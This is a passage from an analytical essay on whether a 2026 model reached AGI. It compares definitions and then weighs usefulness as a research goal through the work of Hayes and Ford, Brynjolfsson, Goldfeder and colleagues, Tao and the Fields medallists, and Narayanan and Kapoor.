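| Fridman's question to Huang | Starts a business and builds it to $1 billion | Untested | No published trial |
| Legg and Hutter | Rewards across all computable environments | Untested | Nobody can calculate the score, and it has no pass mark |
| Wozniak | Makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Not met | Astra has no body |
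| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Not met | Far fewer than eight achieved |

Several of these entries are debatable. Someone who thinks the charter includes building and nursing would mark it "not met", and others could call the coffee test "untested" until somebody puts Astra in a robot. But no reasonable set of changes would turn every entry into a pass.

Astra meets two of the definitions, but weaker models had already met them, so they don't support September 2026 as the date AGI arrived. The strict definitions remain unmet or untested. ARC Prize's definition comes closest to supporting that date, because Astra's score on its test was a large jump, but ARC Prize declined to call the result AGI.

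*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* found a similar pattern using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It tested a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against the main kinds of definition. A definition based on performance supported the claim, but those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and learning did not. Under an economic definition, the claim couldn't be settled without evidence that machines were replacing labour.

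### Facts or words

One way to test whether a dispute is about words is to restate it without the disputed word. Without "AGI", Brockman and Marcus agree on more than one would expect. Both think that Astra is a real advance, and Marcus doesn't challenge its ARC-AGI-3 score. People have to choose whether a system without a body can count as general, and whether "human-level" refers to a typical adult or to the best professional, but they don't need a new experiment to do so.

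The dispute over memory involves both kinds of disagreement. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, can let Astra keep notes during a long job and search its earlier work after the model's working space has filled up. Brockman thinks a system that learns by writing things down is still learning, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think comparable aids hide a weak memory. Whether notes count as memory is a question about words, but it is a factual question whether a model that relies on them can keep track of a job for six months.

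So the more important dispute is the factual one about robustness. The dispute over whether AGI "has arrived" is mostly about words, and more test scores may not settle it. The paper on definitions draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described certain concepts as "essentially contested" because they combine description with approval. Calling something intelligent is partly praise, so people who value different abilities will keep disagreeing about which machines deserve the word.

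Some disputes over words end when people accept someone's authority to settle them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet", and Pluto no longer counted as one. AI has no such body. The paper therefore proposes asking who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who outside can check it and who may revise it. It adds that profiting from a definition doesn't make it false. OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia sells the chips, so there is reason to want an outside check on their executives' claims. That check would need a definition with a pass mark, and neither Brockman nor Huang had supplied one.

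## Whether usefulness should set the goal

A laboratory could aim to build useful systems without first settling what counts as AGI. Critics of the field have recommended something like this since at least 1995, for different reasons. Some object to copying people or replacing them, while others object to building one system for everything or treating solved problems as ends in themselves.

### Aeroplanes and birds

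In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford argued that AI researchers should stop copying people, as engineers had stopped copying birds. Early designers of flying machines gave them flapping wings, and around 1900 an inventor patented a flying suit covered in feathers. Hayes and Ford think this was reasonable when nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. Progress came when the Wright brothers divided the problem into parts, such as lift, steering and the ratio of power to weight, and solved them one at a time. Engineers discovered the basic wing shape that produces lift by experimenting with artificial flyers, and only then recognised it in a gull's wing.

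French used his seagull test to argue that a test modelled on birds rejects helicopters. Hayes and Ford add that imitation slows engineers down. They point out that the world has no shortage of people, so a machine that merely matches one adds little. They would prefer machines that amplify human thought as hydraulic power amplifies muscles. Critics called the specialised AI programs of the time "brittle" because they worked only in their own field, but hardly anyone criticises other machines for that. Hayes and Ford looked forward to owning several "useful idiot savants", including one to mow the lawn and one to prepare their taxes.

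Recent work in mathematics supports part of this argument. Timothy Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by working out how people do it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) admits that language models can now prove interesting theorems without any of the group's insights. Copying human methods was therefore unnecessary. But the models were trained on mathematics that people had written, whereas nobody built an aeroplane by training it on recordings of birds.

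The comparison with flight is also an argument against imitation, not against breadth. An aeroplane looks little like a bird, yet it can carry passengers, post or water for fighting fires. A laboratory could likewise stop using people as its model and still aim to build one system that does many things.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, objects that Hayes and Ford treated a thought experiment as the design for a practical one. In his account, Turing would have been happy to start with chess, but Turing's critics dismissed it as rule-bound and demanded mastery of language. Gonçalves adds that researchers have learned something important from machines that pass the test, namely that a system can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. GPT-5 can pass for a person in conversation and does some professional work as well as experts do,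 whereas Hayes and Ford had expected a truly human-like program to be "nearly useless".

### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson worries about what happens if the imitation succeeds. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) distinguishes automation, in which a machine takes over what a person already does, from augmentation, in which it lets people do something new. Employers still need workers whose abilities a machine has augmented, so those workers can insist on a share of what they produce. Workers whom a machine can replace lose that bargaining power. A government could still share out the wealth of a fully automated economy, but everyone else would then depend on the people who controlled the machines. The "trap" is that people without power would have no way to improve their position.

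Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation creates more wealth than automation. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated all the work done 3,500 years ago, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free pottery, but their health and living standards would still have been far below ours. Most of the value created since then came from new goods and services, and 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

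He explains why researchers and businesses automate anyway. A researcher who copies a human ability already knows the task is possible. A manager can replace one task at a time without reorganising the company. Taxes also favour machines in the United States, where the top federal rate in 2021 was 37 per cent on income from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

Engineers would find this distinction hard to apply, because the same machine can augment workers or replace them. Suppose a program lets each translator do five times as much work. If lower prices lead customers to order twice as much translation, the industry needs 40 per cent of its translators. If customers order ten times as much, the industry needs twice as many translators. Jet engines, Brynjolfsson's own example, had the second effect. They made each pilot far more productive, but air travel grew so much that airlines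 employed more pilots. He acknowledges in a note that the distinction is clear in theory but can be "trickier in practice".

Gonçalves makes a similar objection with the example of nineteenth-century knitting frames. A frame arguably augmented its operator, but it also deprived several other workers of their livelihoods. He also doubts Brynjolfsson's example of Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of giving existing shops robot cashiers. He asks how much bargaining power Amazon's subcontracted workers have.

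A laboratory could still follow a simpler version of the advice by choosing tasks that nobody can do now, which would avoid replacing anyone directly. It wouldn't have to give up breadth, and Brynjolfsson concedes that narrow systems "founder when unexpected problems or unusual circumstances arise". He later co-authored the AGI Score with Hendrycks. This is consistent with his argument, because measuring how closely machines match people can help show when machines might replace them.

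"The Turing Trap" is an argument for making machines useful to workers. It is a weak argument for usefulness in general, since a machine that replaces workers may be extremely useful to their employer.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

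They expect specialised systems to win because resources are limited. In biology, an animal with traits suited to several environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. In machine learning, training on several tasks helps when the tasks have a common structure, but unrelated tasks can interfere with each other when they use the same parts of a model, which researchers call negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers chose its training and structure for that one problem. They conclude that protein folding and household tasks such as folding laundry should be handled by separate AI systems.

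AlphaFold shows that a specialist can succeed. To show that a broad system would have done worse, someone would have to build one with the same resources, and Goldfeder and colleagues report no such comparison. They also make a large exception by allowing that a broad system may match a specialist if it specialises internally, for instance by sending different requests to different parts of the model. They point out that some large models already do this. But if every successful broad system counts as a specialist on the inside, no result could count against their claim, and users would still have one system that does everything.

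Goldfeder and colleagues' definition of SAI also requires a good deal of generality. It covers "any task humans can do", which is broader than the OpenAI charter's "most economically valuable work". A system with SAI may specialise once it has a job, but before that it must be able to learn almost any job. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, and they object mainly to his use of the word "general" and to benchmarks based on human performance. But their definition requires a system to exceed humans, so a tester would still need a human baseline.

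The proposed measure is also incomplete. Suppose one system learns to sort a company's letters in an hour, using 10,000 labelled examples, and another takes two days but needs only 20 examples. Which one learns faster depends on whether the tester counts time or examples. A company with 50 labelled letters could use only the second. The tester also has to choose how accurate the sorting must be and, if the systems learn several tasks at different speeds, how much each task counts.

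SAI comes with more practical advice than most definitions of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from patterns in unlabelled data, and world models, which let it simulate the results of possible actions before choosing one. However, they say that SAI doesn't require a particular design, so their advice comes from their views about how machines learn best. A researcher could accept it while still aiming at AGI.

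### When solving problems is only a proxy

In mathematics, AI companies reached a goal that looked useful, and many of the people they might have helped objected. On 11 September 2026, Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

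The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, sometimes for decades, until students could learn them from a textbook. A company that uses famous problems as a benchmark can announce the answer without discussing or simplifying the ideas behind it.

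The medallists' worry is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay from the previous month, shows how this could happen. He begins with a simple goal for problem-solving and keeps finding ways in which someone could meet it without helping mathematics:

1. Solve as many unsolved problems as possible. This would produce many false proofs.
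2. Verify the solutions as well. A computer could then confirm a long proof that nobody understands.
3. Explain them clearly too. AI may polish a text so thoroughly that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, and readers can't tell where to slow down.
4. Make sure that other mathematicians digest and accept the results. This depends on people, and neither authors nor their tools can do it for them.
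5. Incorporate the results into the definitive theory of the field, in the form that students will learn.

There is some evidence that AI work concentrates on the first step. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 papers by people who had worked on the same problems. The AI accounts put more emphasis on resolving the problem. They also emphasized connecting ideas from different fields more, which is harder to reconcile with the medallists' fears. The study compares what people and companies published, not how they worked, and a company announcing a breakthrough will tend to concentrate on the answer.

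Some mathematicians rejected the declaration's account of what mathematics is for. Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, didn't sign it. He says mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, so they can build on machine-checked proofs in the same way. In the same piece, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding matters but points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. He thinks it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at what universities rewarded.

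The medallists' warning applies to useful goals as much as to AGI. A count of solved problems is far more specific than "general intelligence" and measures something many people want. A company that switched to this count as its goal would have a clearer target but, according to the medallists, could do more harm.

### Useful to whom

Each of these proposals leaves open whose purposes matter. Hayes and Ford want machines to be "somehow useful to humans". Brynjolfsson cares especially about workers, and the Fields medallists speak for mathematicians. Goldfeder and colleagues include "utility" in their definition to exclude an unlimited number of pointless tasks, but admit they haven't defined the term. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, and leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument.

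That choice can decide which system a laboratory builds. Suppose it has the money to develop only one system, either one that predicts share prices a fraction of a second ahead or one that finds a drug for a disease of poor countries. The first might earn far more, while the second might easily win a public vote. Both tasks are beyond what people can do, and the same learning system might master either one, so SAI gives the laboratory no reason to prefer one to the other. Judging usefulness requires weighting tasks, just as judging intelligence does, and prices are only one possible set of weights. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' call for very specific goals therefore applies to SAI too.

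Breadth can also be useful in itself, because developers don't know everything that people will want. Suppose a specialist scores 95 on one task and 0 on all others, while a broad system scores 85 on everything. If every request is equally important, the specialist does better on average only if its task makes up more than about 89 per cent of requests. By this measure, the broad system is the better choice for a public chatbot, and the specialist for a machine that will only ever do one job. But the calculation doesn't include the harm that mistakes cause, and in a task where every error is dangerous, ten extra points could matter more than all the other requests combined.

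A customer who can afford both a specialist system and a broad one would use the specialist for its own task and the broad system for everything else. Similarly, Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest possible specialists for important work such as medicine and combining them when necessary.

### Specialists and general models compared

Broad models now do work that once seemed to require a specialist. Tao reports that websites that collect open mathematical problems, such as the Erdős problems database, already contain dozens of proofs written by AI, and he expects many of them to be right. But quite a few are still waiting for an expert who is willing to check them, and until then they meet only the first of Tao's five goals. Several of the people who submitted these proofs have said that they aren't qualified to check them.

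Tao describes a more systematic test, called First Proof. Mathematicians from many fields contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Experts marked solutions by four AI systems that used models publicly available in May 2026. At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Because the problems came from so many fields, the result is good evidence of breadth within mathematics, but the test didn't compare the systems with a specialised program.

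Direct comparisons have gone both ways:

| Task | Specialised approach | Broad approach | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (2025) | A chess engine | A language model on its own | Specialist |
| Proving theorems (2026) | Programs based on how people find proofs | Language models | Broad |
| ARC-AGI-3, without company settings (2026) | Frieder's system: 75.56% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% | Specialist |
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's settings (2026) | Frieder's system: 75.56% | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% | Broad |

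None of these comparisons gave both sides the same resources. Frieder's system had only one graphics card, so its score is more impressive than it looks in the table. Gowers's experience is evidence against building in knowledge of how people prove theorems, but Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish such knowledge from specialisation. They expect that engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but that the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. A language model trained only on mathematics would test the benefit of specialising better than the programs of Gowers's group did.

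General and specialist systems are also becoming harder to tell apart. Frieder adapted a general language model to the games, so much of his specialist's ability came from broad training. A general system can also use specialists. In their May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how a future agent could play superhuman chess by downloading and running a chess engine, even if its own language model plays badly. The engine would still play better chess for its cost, but the agent could do other tasks too, such as booking a tournament hall.

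Laboratories often have to decide when to specialise. They can train one broad model and adapt it to each job, or build a model for a single job from the beginning. The evidence so far favours the first approach for language and mathematics. It gives much less guidance about problems such as protein folding, where the data look nothing like text.

### Whether reaching AGI would change anything

Another reason to pay less attention to AGI, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, is that nobody could act on the news that it had arrived. They contrast AGI, which has no obvious threshold, with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. A nuclear explosion clearly showed that the bomb worked, and the bomb immediately affected the war. They expect AGI's economic effects to take decades, because businesses first have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work.

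They also argue that the OpenAI charter's definition describes the state of the world rather than an AI system. Whether a machine can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so laboratory tests can't show that a model outperforms humans at most valuable work. They think developers have to make AI useful one field at a time, and noted in 2025 that nobody had yet released a useful travel-booking agent.

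This is a strong argument against treating AGI as a milestone. Announcing AGI once had real consequences under the clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but the companies have since removed it. Scores on tests of paid work have risen a lot since 2025, but this doesn't refute the argument, because those tests measure what models can do, not how many businesses use them. The argument is weaker against AGI as a research target, because a research target doesn't need a clear end point.

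Breadth may also matter for judging risk. Suppose a harmful plan requires five skills and a system has four of them. Anyone who wants to carry out the plan has to find a person with the fifth, and that person may refuse or go to the police. If the system gains the fifth skill, this obstacle disappears, even if the system gets no better at the other four. Testing each skill separately would show only a small change.

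Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this confuses capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, with power, which depends on what people allow it to access. They expect business incentives and regulation to keep humans in charge. But people need to know what a system can do, including how it could combine its skills, before they can decide how much access is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of AI that can improve itself, though they think definitions of AGI don't capture this.

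Narayanan also seems to regard breadth as informative. According to a comment in the forum thread *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, he said in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) and a group of forecasters who expect far more radical change agree that AI will be a normal technology "before strong AGI". Both groups found it useful to refer to such a threshold, though they disagree about a great deal.

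A threshold for breadth would still be inadequate as the only warning of danger. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, warns that AI with very uneven abilities may already be dangerous. He wants scientists to evaluate those abilities directly. A laboratory that aims only at useful products therefore needs to test for specific dangers and also track the breadth of its systems, which it may increase unintentionally.

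### What a useful goal would specify

"Make AI useful in medicine" is about as vague as "make AI more intelligent". To turn it into a research target, a laboratory could specify four things:

- **User:** nurses at rural clinics that have no specialist in reading X-rays.
- **Task:** decide which chest X-rays a specialist must see the same day.
- **Measure:** serious cases missed and patients referred unnecessarily, at clinics that did not help to build the system, compared with what the nurses achieve without it.
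- **Cost of error:** one missed serious case counts as much as 50 unnecessary referrals.

How much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary referral can change which system is better. Suppose that in 1,000 X-rays, system A misses two serious cases and makes 100 unnecessary referrals, while system B misses five and makes 20. If a missed case counts as 50 unnecessary referrals, A's errors total 200 and B's total 270, so A is better. If it counts as only 20, the totals are 140 for A and 120 for B, so B is better. The engineers can't find the right figure in the test results. They would have to ask patients, nurses and whoever pays for the referrals, and these groups may disagree.

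Even a goal this specific can go wrong as Tao describes. The system might meet the target while nurses gradually lose the ability to read X-rays themselves, so the laboratory would have to check their skills periodically and revise the goal if necessary. Some of the most important results also arrive too late to guide daily work. Tao's final goal for mathematics depends on what textbooks contain many years later, but an engineer choosing between two designs this month needs an earlier sign, such as the experts' marks in First Proof.

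Once the goal is specified, the laboratory still has to choose what kind of system to build. It could train a small model on X-rays alone or adapt a large general one, then compare their errors and costs at the same clinics. The general model might do better because it can also use the nurse's notes, which may show that the patient recently had surgery. That advantage would give the laboratory a reason to want breadth even without a definition of AGI.
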